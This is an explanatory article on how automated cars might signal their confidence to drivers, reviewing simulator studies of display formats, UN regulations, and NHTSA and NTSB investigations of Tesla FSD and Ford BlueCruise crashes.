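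Wrong signals affected trust less in an experiment by Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* In it, 61 drivers took a 35-minute motorway ride in a simulated Level 4 car with a strip of lights around the cockpit. Green meant normal driving, orange meant a possible problem that the car could manage, and red meant the driver had to take over. The lights were always right for 30 drivers. The other 31 got four false orange alerts on uneventful stretches, each with a sound and a symbol, and their lights stayed green when the car braked for a slow truck and for a deer.

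After a false alert, drivers rated their understanding of the car 16 to 25 points lower, out of 100, than in ordinary driving. But the faulty signals had no overall effect on trust. Bad driving did lower trust, by 17 to 26 points when the lane markings disappeared and the car zigzagged. This seems to conflict with the results of Kunze and colleagues, whose drivers adjusted their trust based on the display. One explanation is that their car drove smoothly until the end, so people had little besides the display to judge it by, while drivers who have seen a car zigzag may care much less about its lights.

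Drivers looked at the road more when the lights turned orange, even when nothing was there. So false alerts didn't make the signal useless, at least within half an hour. But in interviews afterwards, drivers often said they had understood the false alerts, for instance because they assumed the car had noticed something they had missed. If people explain away false alerts like this, they won't learn how unreliable the signal is. They also can't check the signal by looking at the road, because the road looks empty to them whether the alert was false or they overlooked something.

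### When the display is reassuring

A missing warning could do more harm than a false one, and it is harder to study. When the lights stayed green during the truck and deer events, drivers in Manchon and colleagues' experiment still noticed something was happening. Their gaze differed from their gaze in ordinary driving and wasn't detectably different from when the lights turned orange. They probably noticed the car slowing from 128 to 80 km/h within a few seconds. In a dangerous failure, like the stopped car that the system never detects, the driver's own car wouldn't slow down to provide that cue.

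Drivers might also watch the road less when the display shows high confidence. In Helldin and colleagues' study, drivers who saw the boxes spent more time on other tasks than those who didn't, although they still took over faster. People who saw the heart solved more puzzles when it beat slowly than when it beat fast, so a reassuring reading did change how they divided their attention. But they never solved as many as the group without the display, partly because they kept checking it.

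Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, note that a reliable system promotes trust but may make people worse at monitoring it. *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), a Virginia Tech thesis, reports an experiment with 53 people in which drivers took longer to take over when the car's assistant was highly reliable. More information from the assistant helped in one case, but only when the assistant was reliable. Hopkins worries that takeover requests, which tend to increase trust, may lead drivers to expect one before every failure.

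The experiments with the heart, the boxes in Hopkins's simulator and the strip of lights can't show how much margin drivers lose when a display is reassuring during a failure, because the car never failed dangerously in that situation. A rough calculation can show how large the loss would have to be to cancel out the display's benefit. Suppose a display adds 1.1 seconds of margin in every failure it flags, and a reassuring reading takes some margin away in every failure it misses. If it flags half of all failures, the two effects cancel out when the loss is also 1.1 seconds. If it flags only 10%, they cancel out when the loss is 0.12 seconds (0.1 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9). In the earlier example of an idealized monitor, 10% was the share of failures it still flagged after engineers had cut false alarms to one every five hours.

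Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track results suggest that the loss could be much larger than 0.12 seconds, since high-trust drivers began steering 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers. If a falsely reassuring display delayed people by that much, it would have to flag at least 42% of failures to help on average. That figure is only an illustration, because trust may not have caused the delay, and an extra second matters far more to a driver who has two seconds than to one who has seven. Still, a display that misses most failures could easily be worse than having no display.

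### What happens after the first half-hour

Most participants in these simulators had another task to do, so much of the display's benefit may have come from getting them to look up. A Level 2 driver should already be looking at the road, as the drivers who crashed on the test track were. To help drivers who are already looking, a display would have to change what they expect the car to do next. Beller and colleagues found that participants better understood that the system could fail, but that may not be enough to change their expectations.

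Participants were also unusually well prepared for the failure. Kunze and colleagues gave theirs 30 to 40 minutes of practice, including several emergency manoeuvres, immediately before a briefing and the main drive. Hopkins taught hers the system's limits and tested what they had learned. Few car owners get such preparation, and none get it shortly before each failure.

Failures were also far too common. Kunze and colleagues included only one in 20 minutes because they thought repeated failures would be unrealistic, but that is still more than 800 times the rate of one every 278 hours assumed earlier for ordinary driving. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people detected fewer failures as failures became rarer, and a study in which people missed changes in an uncertainty display while monitoring it for a long time. They doubt that drivers would keep up the effort of checking a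 display over long periods, especially if the car was driving safely. The Ulm study covered three days, but its participants spent an average of only 81 minutes on it, including the questionnaires.

People in simulator and video studies also know that they can't get hurt and that researchers are watching, which could make them less careful or more alert than they would be on the road.

A carmaker could find out whether a display helps on real roads by putting the same monitor in every car of a test fleet, showing its confidence to half the drivers and only recording it for the rest. At one dangerous failure every 278 hours, 150 cars driven for an hour a day would have about 200 failures in a year. If the drivers' safety margins varied as much as they did in the fog experiment, 200 failures would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 seconds between the two groups' margins. The trial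 would also test the display with a realistic number of false alarms. With the detector from the earlier example, each driver with the display would get about 1,300 in the year, while the drivers in Manchon and colleagues' study got four.

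## How a confidence signal should be presented

The heart, the boxes, the face and the strip of lights were tested in separate experiments with different roads, tasks and failures, so the results can't show which display works best. That would require testing several designs under the same conditions. Most such comparisons measured which design people understood or liked, not whether anyone avoided a crash. They can rule out some bad designs but can't show that a good one makes driving safer.

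### A number, a symbol or a warning

People seem to read different formats about equally well. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by Noah and colleagues on displays for automated lane keeping. People were about equally accurate at matching a display to the level of reliability it was meant to show, whether it used a quantity, a rough category or a picture. Research outside driving also found that graphics worked as well as words or numbers.

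A different problem with a percentage is that an accurate one would hardly change. While the earlier detector that catches 95% of failures is silent, the chance of getting through the next ten seconds without a failure is 99.99995%. When the detector goes off, that chance falls to 99.9%. The risk has risen about 1,900-fold, but the driver would see the number drop by only a tenth of a percentage point. The number would have to measure something else, such as visibility, to look alarming, and the driver would then have to work out what that means for safety.

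Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020) tested four formats for showing confidence on five people in Munich, in *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective Evaluation ...?* The percentage and a vertical bar tied for first, ahead of a coloured ring, and everyone ranked smileys last. But four of the five thought the bar showed the time remaining. The participants also found the percentage stressful and its 5% steps unrealistically exact.

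Five people are too few to settle much, but the complaint about 5% steps is sound. On damaged photographs, even the best method that Ovadia and colleagues tested was often off by more than 5 percentage points. A display that distinguishes 80% from 85% would show differences that the software can't reliably measure.

Two or three levels are probably enough, provided that each calls for a different response. Participants in Munich had trouble interpreting a medium, yellow level in every format. Yellow would be easier to understand if it always called for the same action, such as moving a foot over the brake.

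### Colour, size and movement

Kunze and colleagues' main experiment compared 11 ways of drawing a graded signal in augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the driver's view of the road. Nine of the designs were still and two moved or flashed, and all were shown on a monitor. Half of the 46 participants saw graphics about steering, and half saw graphics about braking and accelerating. Participants sorted three versions of each design by urgency, such as a blue, a purple and a red one. The researchers used the word "urgency" because people in pilot studies had struggled with the idea of a system's uncertainty, which suggests that drivers may also struggle to understand a confidence display.

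People agreed most on the order when the signal used colour. On a scale where 1 means that everybody chose the same order and 0.5 means no agreement, colour scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for braking. The coarseness of a pattern scored only 0.52 for braking. People also liked colour best, rating it 83 out of 100 for steering and 79 for braking, compared with 68 and 59 for the runners-up.

Some map-making conventions had the opposite of their intended effect. Blurred edges suggest doubtful data on a map, but participants tended to sort sharper edges as more urgent. A carmaker that blurred the graphics as confidence fell could therefore make a problem look less urgent.

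The participants could compare all three versions side by side, which a driver can't do. In *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*, Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018) showed 25 people one level of uncertainty at a time, on a 50-centimetre strip of lights above the centre console of a simulator. These participants answered questions on a tablet without looking directly at the strip. After seeing all four levels in order, they saw them again in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how well each light matched each level.

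| What changed | How logical (1 to 7) | How interrupting (1 to 7) | Smallest lead of the right level over the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Pulse rate | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Length of the lit section | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Speed of movement | 5.0 | 3.5 | half the levels misjudged |
| Brightness | 4.3 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Position | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Position was the easiest to read but seemed the least logical. Colour got the best ratings on both counts. Its lead was small, though, which suggests that people sometimes confused neighbouring colours, so four levels may already be too many. The strip ran from blue to red because people with red-green colour blindness find traffic-light colours hard to tell apart. Most of the five people in Munich liked traffic-light colours, but blue to red is the safer choice.

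### One value or one for each function

A single confidence value can hide which part of the driving is in doubt. A car may follow its lane well but struggle to judge the distance to the lorry ahead, in which case the driver should get ready to brake, not to steer. Kunze and colleagues also cite research in which people who used several automated aids trusted them as a group instead of judging each one separately. One unreliable function could therefore lower drivers' trust in others that work well.

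Showing a separate uncertainty value for each function also has drawbacks. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this approach in a simulator and found that its effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, with less experienced drivers benefiting most. Interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major obstacle to any benefit.

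A reasonable compromise would be to show one overall signal during normal driving, so that drivers have nothing extra to monitor, and to identify the affected function only when confidence drops. This design needs its own test, because drivers might use up time they need to respond in working out which function is affected.

### Dashboard, windscreen or the edge of vision

The dashboard is a convenient place for a display, but drivers have to look down to read it, and those who used the heart display found checking it an effort. Kunze's 2019 Loughborough University thesis, *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, compared the heart display with one that drivers could notice without looking straight at it. Drivers with the new display checked it less often and reported less effort, and the benefits for trust and driving performance remained.

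The lights may not have produced all of the benefit. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the display also made the seat vibrate at the highest level of uncertainty.

Regulation gives carmakers another reason to keep confidence displays off the dashboard. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor where the driver is looking, and the dashboard doesn't count as an area relevant to driving. If the driver looks away from the relevant areas for five seconds at more than 10 km/h, the car must prompt them to look back. A driver could glance at a confidence display on the dashboard, but studying it for five seconds would trigger the prompt.

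Putting the signal on the windscreen instead could distract drivers. Kunze and colleagues cite research on head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view. When the information wasn't tied to objects on the road, people concentrated on the display and did worse at their task than with a display lower down, even though they liked the head-up display more.

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), from Seeing Machines, a maker of driver-monitoring systems, summarizes a related experiment by Gerber and colleagues in which company staff took part. People watched videos while the car drove itself. The researchers concluded that a head-up uncertainty display alone may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. Interrupting the video made people switch back and forth between it and the road, but didn't significantly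 affect what they remembered of it. Combining the interruptions with the display looked more promising.

Lights at the edge of vision are the best-supported choice for a Level 3 driver who is looking at a phone. A Level 2 driver should already be looking ahead, so an overlay that marks objects the car has detected with low confidence might be more useful. But the overlay can't mark an object the car has missed, so an unmarked stretch of road might look safer than it is.

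### Sight, sound or vibration

Sound and vibration can reach drivers wherever they are looking. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving*, Peintner and colleagues (2023) tested visual, sound and vibration signals with 34 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Compared with no confidence information, sound and vibration improved user experience, trust and perceived safety. In critical situations, participants also interacted less with their other task when they received confidence information.

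The last result is the most encouraging for safety. The gains in trust are less clearly good, because the signals concerned critical situations, in which drivers may need to trust the car less. A pleasant sound would be a poor warning if it alerted drivers to a problem but made them feel safer about it.

Vibration can also tell the driver where the problem is. Krüger and colleagues gave 14 drivers a waist belt with 16 small motors. The side that vibrated showed the direction of an approaching vehicle, and the strength showed how soon a collision would happen if nothing changed. With t as the number of seconds left, the strength was

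(9 − t) ÷ 9

and zero if t was more than 9. A vehicle 6 seconds away produced a third of the full strength, and one 3 seconds away produced two thirds. When the simulated sensors couldn't tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions about once a second.

Drivers understood the sweeping signal and used it when they needed it, for example when fog limited their view. Without it, a cautious system would have had to give no signal whenever it couldn't identify the lane. The belt is impractical for most car owners, and 14 people is a small sample, but the idea of showing an uncertain location as a wider area could also work in a seat or a strip of lights.

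### Always on, or only when something changes

Drivers have to keep checking a continuous display, and they can miss changes in it. Hecht and colleagues cite a study of a colour-coded reliability bar in which some participants adjusted their other activities to the bar, but others didn't notice it change. An alert avoids this problem by interrupting the driver, but that also makes a false alert more disruptive than a false reading on a display.

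A display can combine the two by becoming harder to ignore as confidence falls. The ratings of the light strip suggest using colour for lower levels of uncertainty, because it interrupts people least, and a pulse for higher ones. The display can reserve its strongest signal, such as vibration, for the highest level, as Kunze's does.

With the idealized monitor described earlier, a colour that changed at the threshold that catches half of all failures would change falsely about eight times an hour. A seat that vibrated only at the threshold that catches 10% would do so falsely about once every five hours. Drivers might tolerate both rates, but in the 40% of failures that trigger only the colour change, they would benefit only if they noticed a subtle change of colour. A driver absorbed in something else can overlook even an obvious change, so the colour would help some of the time at best.

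Signals should probably also treat rising and falling uncertainty differently. Krüger and colleagues cite an experiment with a vibrating seat in which people found signals for rising uncertainty more intuitive than signals for falling uncertainty. The car could vibrate the seat when uncertainty rises and only turn the light back to blue when it falls.

### Confidence now, or a forecast

A Level 3 driver who wants to answer an email may care less about the car's present confidence than about how much longer it can drive itself. Cars can estimate this, but a traffic jam or new map data can change the estimate. Hecht and colleagues therefore tested a display of the car's confidence in its estimate with five people. Based on the results, they chose a symbol like the signal-strength icon on a phone, with a text label and no colours.

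Thirty-two people each took two simulated drives of about 20 minutes, one with the symbol and one without. Half drove in a city and half on a motorway. They used a phone or tablet while a countdown showed how many minutes of automated driving were left. In three of the four automated stretches of each drive, the countdown jumped by a few minutes.

The symbol had no significant effect on acceptance, trust, usability or frustration. Of the 32 participants, 21 preferred the display without it, and only six felt that it helped them plan their activities. The 16 who had noticed every kind of jump in the countdown had the most reason to value the symbol, but only three of them preferred to have it, compared with eight of the other 16.

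The symbol had little chance to be useful in this test. Nobody explained it beforehand, and people had no deadline that would make a wrong forecast matter. They also heard warnings 28, 14 and 7 seconds before each takeover, whether or not they saw the symbol. Still, these conditions are realistic, and a carmaker would need a good reason to add a symbol that most people didn't want.

Both versions included the countdown, so the result isn't evidence against it. Hecht and colleagues cite earlier work in which such forecasts improved workload, usability or acceptance, depending on the design. A forecast suits limits that the car can anticipate, such as a motorway exit. It can't help when the system fails to detect a stopped car, because a system that could forecast that failure could also avoid it.

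### A cause and an action

A message such as "Glare ahead, be ready to brake" tells the driver where to look and what to do, which a percentage doesn't. Drivers also don't have to interpret the system's uncertainty, which Kunze and colleagues' pilot participants found difficult. But the comparisons of colours, lights, sounds and time estimates didn't test such messages against a percentage, so the evidence for them is indirect.

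The most relevant evidence comes from Tijerina and colleagues' experiment, where a "cry wolf" effect appeared when drivers couldn't see why the car was drifting. A notice that names the cause might help drivers judge whether to act on it. A driver can look at the road to check "lane markings missing" but has no way to check "60% confident".

The message has to come early. At four words a second, the example message takes 1.5 seconds to read, leaving only 0.7 of the 2.2 seconds in the stopped-car case. For sudden dangers, a sound and a braking symbol would be faster. The software also has to identify the cause. It can detect glare, fog or a dirty camera fairly directly, but disagreement among networks about an object doesn't identify a cause. Guessing could make the driver look in the wrong place.

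A fair test would show one group of drivers the percentage, a second the cause, a third the action, and a fourth both the cause and the action. All four groups would get their messages at the same moment and with the same false alarms. The test should include some failures whose real cause differs from the one displayed. Otherwise the messages would be more reliable than a real car's could be, as the boxes in Hopkins's simulator were.

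### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to Level 3 systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing traffic. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The car must recognize every situation in which it needs to hand back control, and must request a takeover with a visual signal plus sound or vibration. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. It must also include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, which shows the driver what to do but not why.

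For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them if the driver doesn't respond. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins this stop, except after a severe fault, and it should generally brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, it would travel 361 metres while waiting and another 163 while braking, so the driver gets at least 19 seconds' notice. For unexpected events, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver much less time.

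Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to tell the driver about its status, its manoeuvres, any detected fault and any action the driver needs to take. The car must also notify the driver, "with appropriate lead time", when it detects that it is approaching one of its limits. This is the closest either regulation comes to requiring a confidence signal, but the limits are measurable conditions that the manufacturer sets, so low confidence about an object on an ordinary road counts only if the manufacturer includes it.

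The car can't detect some limits. The manufacturer must list these and convince the approval authority that the car is safe anyway. Drivers may learn little about how well this works in practice. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026, but the regulator kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

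In these versions, neither regulation requires the car to display its confidence. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent amendments to both for a vote in June 2026, so some details may have changed. A carmaker may add a confidence display to a Level 2 car, but Regulation 171 requires all the system's messages to be timely and unambiguous. A percentage that drivers can't interpret might not meet that standard.

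China and the United States don't belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries adopt these regulations. The 10-second rule in China's new Level 3 standard covers what happens after a takeover request, so a car could satisfy it without ever showing its confidence. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. As of 2025, those standards had no requirements specific to how Level 2 or Level 3 systems inform drivers, which left the choice of a confidence display to the carmaker.

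## What crash investigations show about warnings in service

US carmakers can design their own warnings, but NHTSA can seek a recall if a warning proves defective. In October 2024, the agency opened an inquiry (PE24031) into the software that should alert drivers when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras of a Tesla running FSD.

### A warning for obscured cameras

FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect when the camera images are too poor to drive by and warn the driver. It is probably the closest thing to a confidence display that large numbers of drivers already have. Its task is also easier than that of most monitors researchers have tested, since glare or fog affects much of the image and the software doesn't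 have to identify which object it has missed.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, too late for the driver to stop. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 129 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

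Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception system and the software meant to catch its failures had evidently failed together, which is a risk when both depend on the same cameras.

The fatal crash, in which a Tesla hit a pedestrian, happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them.

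In April 2025, Tesla also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, which would reduce the need for warnings. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it. Even if the technique works in glare, it can't reveal a vehicle that thick fog or dust hides from the camera.

NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which is often the last step before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

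### What NHTSA asked Tesla

The nine crashes can't show whether the detector is badly designed or whether a good detector failed nine times. In a July 2 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for much of the information it would need to find out. For each alert, it asked what confidence threshold triggers it, what research on drivers, if any, went into the design, and whether drivers can swipe the alert away.

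NHTSA asked how many times each of two versions of the detector was right and wrong, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. NHTSA could use these counts to calculate how often the detector misses obscured scenes and how often clear ones set it off. But the counts may come from Tesla's own test images, and a detector could score well on images with very little dust. NHTSA therefore also asked how many of the images show fog, glare or airborne dust.

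NHTSA also wants to know how long the software takes to recognize that something is obscuring the view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. Even a detector that recognized every fog bank could be useless if these steps took too long.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested the effect on drivers. On its face, the change made the alert easier to miss, especially for a driver watching the road, though it made no difference in crashes where the detector never raised an alert. The change might be defensible if false alarms were teaching drivers to ignore the chime. NHTSA also asked about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they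 cause. It wanted to know whether these updates made the detector miss more real cases, as raising a threshold normally does. It is impossible to say whether the less noticeable alert was a reasonable compromise without Tesla's figures.

NHTSA is also investigating what drivers had reason to expect from FSD. It thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it can operate in all conditions. A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over when a yellow message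 appeared.

Tesla had until August 12 to reply. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a published answer, a recall or a decision to close the case. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, so the alert's threshold may stay secret even if Tesla has supplied it.

### Warnings about what the car will do next

A car can surprise its driver even when its cameras have a clear view. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, PE25012, into Teslas that had broken traffic laws with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

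NHTSA accepts Tesla's position that the driver is fully responsible, but is asking whether the car sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver cannot supervise it. NHTSA is treating such behavior as a possible safety defect, which is close to the argument that a supervisor must be able to foresee failures.

In its December 2025 letter *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA says it will consider whether the system's indications are "accurate, conspicuous and sufficiently timely" for safe supervision. A small arrow on the centre screen could show the planned turn accurately and in good time but not be conspicuous, since few drivers would notice it while watching the junction.

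If the screen showed a green light when the real one was red, the driver could see that the car had made a mistake, even if the car's confidence was high. A planned path that runs through a parked van would reveal a mistake in the same way. Some complaints alleged that the car had displayed the wrong signal. If the screen correctly shows red and the car goes anyway, the driver gets no such clue.

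At least some of the cars in the red-light crashes seem to have stopped completely before driving on. This failure is especially misleading because stopping is a driver's best evidence that the car has detected the light. An attentive driver may still recover. If the car pulls away at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds, it will stop after only about 3 metres. A sudden move into an oncoming lane at speed leaves far less room, and NHTSA notes that some drivers seem to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

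NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the violation and includes how the car classified the signal, what it planned to do and what it showed the driver. These records could show whether perception or planning was at fault.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. An owner driving through for the first time couldn't have known about it, but someone with reports from many cars could have. When a failure is tied to one place, a repair or a map-based warning would be more useful than a general confidence score.

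### What two Fords detected before they crashed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, obtained more detailed data on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera monitors their gaze. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary vehicles at night in early 2024. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

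In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford drove at 72 mph into two cars in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed the driver of a car that had apparently broken down and another driver who had stopped to help.

The Philadelphia car saved the last two seconds of readings from its combined camera and radar system:

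| Time before impact | What the system reported | Confidence (0 to 5) | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | Moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, about 5 metres to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle | 0 | None |
| 0.4 seconds | Stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 seconds | Stationary vehicle 8 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| Impact | Stationary vehicle | 0 | Requested |

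The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. A camera image from one second before the crash shows the stationary car about 30 metres ahead, but the camera's software detected no threat.

Ford's automatic emergency braking needs a confidence of 5 to act, so the low score kept it from braking. The collision warning has no such threshold, but the car requested it only in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, which was far too late to help. The NTSB couldn't establish whether the driver received it.

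Putting that confidence score on the dashboard wouldn't have helped, because it was 0 when the system was tracking a real car, when it reported an empty lane, and when it had finally detected the car it was about to hit. The score was designed to signal the brakes when a threat was certain. To warn a driver, the car would have needed to estimate the chance that the sensors had missed something in the lane.

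The San Antonio car's main recording module saved nothing about the crash. Its other records show that automatic braking was switched on but the car never triggered it. What the sensors detected is therefore unknown, so the display that would have been useless in Philadelphia might conceivably have helped in San Antonio.

### What the cars told their drivers

Ford could have explained one weakness of BlueCruise to drivers without any estimate of the system's confidence. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, even one it has detected. The owner's manual doesn't say this specifically, though it does warn that cruise control is no substitute for a crash-avoidance system and that the car may have trouble detecting vehicles without tail lights at night. The 65 mph limit is a fixed rule that Ford chose, and it causes the kind of regular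 failure that people are best able to learn. A short message whenever the car passed 65 mph would have been accurate every time, though drivers might soon have stopped noticing it.

The known alerts before both crashes were about where the drivers were looking. The San Antonio driver received two, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each combined a visual message with a chime and meant that he had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds. He was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. He spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the screen, in three glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds between glances and for the final 0.2 seconds before impact.

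The car gave no further alert because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the 5-second timer. It classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. During the last 5 seconds, the monitor recorded that she was looking through the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the driver-facing camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone sit in the same position and look at a phone there, the monitor classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. The monitor was therefore probably wrong about the driver's attention, at a time when the driving system assigned no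 confidence to the obstacle ahead.

Alcohol also played a part. The NTSB estimates that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Police found no sign that the San Antonio driver was drunk, but the man he hit had a blood alcohol level roughly four times the limit, which may be why the Honda was stopped in the middle of a motorway.

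### Would a better warning have saved them?

In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres away, 12 seconds before reaching it. Braking at 6 m/s², he would have needed about 93 metres to stop, so he had roughly 9 seconds to react. He could have stopped in time without knowing the system's confidence if he had looked up for long enough to see that the Honda wasn't moving.

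Expectations still matter because they affect what people see. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver who thought the car would handle a stopped vehicle also had less reason to look up. The NTSB blamed the crash on distraction that stemmed from relying too much on the automation, and listed the system's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

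Speed made the Philadelphia crash much harder to avoid. The stopped cars were visible from about 160 metres if nothing was in the way. With the same hard braking, that left the driver about 2.4 seconds to react at 71 mph, and would have left 6.3 seconds at the 45 mph limit. The car that swerved may have blocked the view for some of that time, but the Ford recorded too little for investigators to tell. Compared with those reaction times, the best displays in the simulator experiments, which tested sober drivers, added about 1.1 seconds to their safety margins.

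Ford makes its speed-limit assistance optional, and drivers who use it can still set the cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. The car's map showed the ordinary limit of 55 mph for this stretch, not the reduced limit. Requiring the car to keep closer to the posted limit would help even if nobody could predict the failure.

In its six new recommendations, the NTSB asks for cars to count repeated short glances away from the road and to detect phones held in the driver's line of sight. It also wants Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to limit speeding. None of the recommendations calls for a display of the system's confidence. That seems the right order of priority for these two crashes, since a distracted driver who misses a stopped car may just as easily miss a message about confidence. But a driver who is watching the road still needs to know that the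 car won't slow down.

By 2024, the NTSB had already seen these problems in crashes of Teslas on Autopilot in Williston (2016) and Delray Beach (2019), Florida, and in Culver City and Mountain View, California (both 2018). In Williston, the car failed to distinguish a white trailer from the sky. The NTSB found in all four cases that overreliance on the automation had contributed to the driver's inattention. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone. After Williston, the NTSB urged carmakers to find a better way to monitor drivers than sensing their hands on the wheel. Ford's camera was an improvement of this kind, but both Ford drivers still stopped paying attention.

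### Ford's and Tesla's defence

Ford defends its 65 mph rule as a way to avoid false alarms. At high speeds, a car has to identify stopped vehicles from further away, where its sensors may mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for one. Braking suddenly for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash. Ford told the NTSB that its approach was in line with the rest of the industry, and that it wouldn't expect current camera and radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

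This is a reasonable argument against braking at the first faint radar signal, but a weaker one against slowing gently, and it doesn't justify leaving the rule out of the manual. Regulators also expect the technology to improve. From September 2029, a US safety standard will require most new cars to brake automatically for a stopped vehicle and avoid hitting it at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the car must still brake automatically but doesn't have to avoid the collision.

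Even late braking can save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began to brake hard 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. Using an earlier study of rear-end crashes, it put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. No confidence display has been shown to have a benefit that large, and automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything.

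Tesla's defence rests mainly on its overall crash rate. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with 699,000 for the average US driver. A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with features such as automatic braking active. These go about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, which reduces FSD's advantage from more than seven times to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. Part of the remaining advantage may exist because drivers use FSD on easier roads or in better weather.

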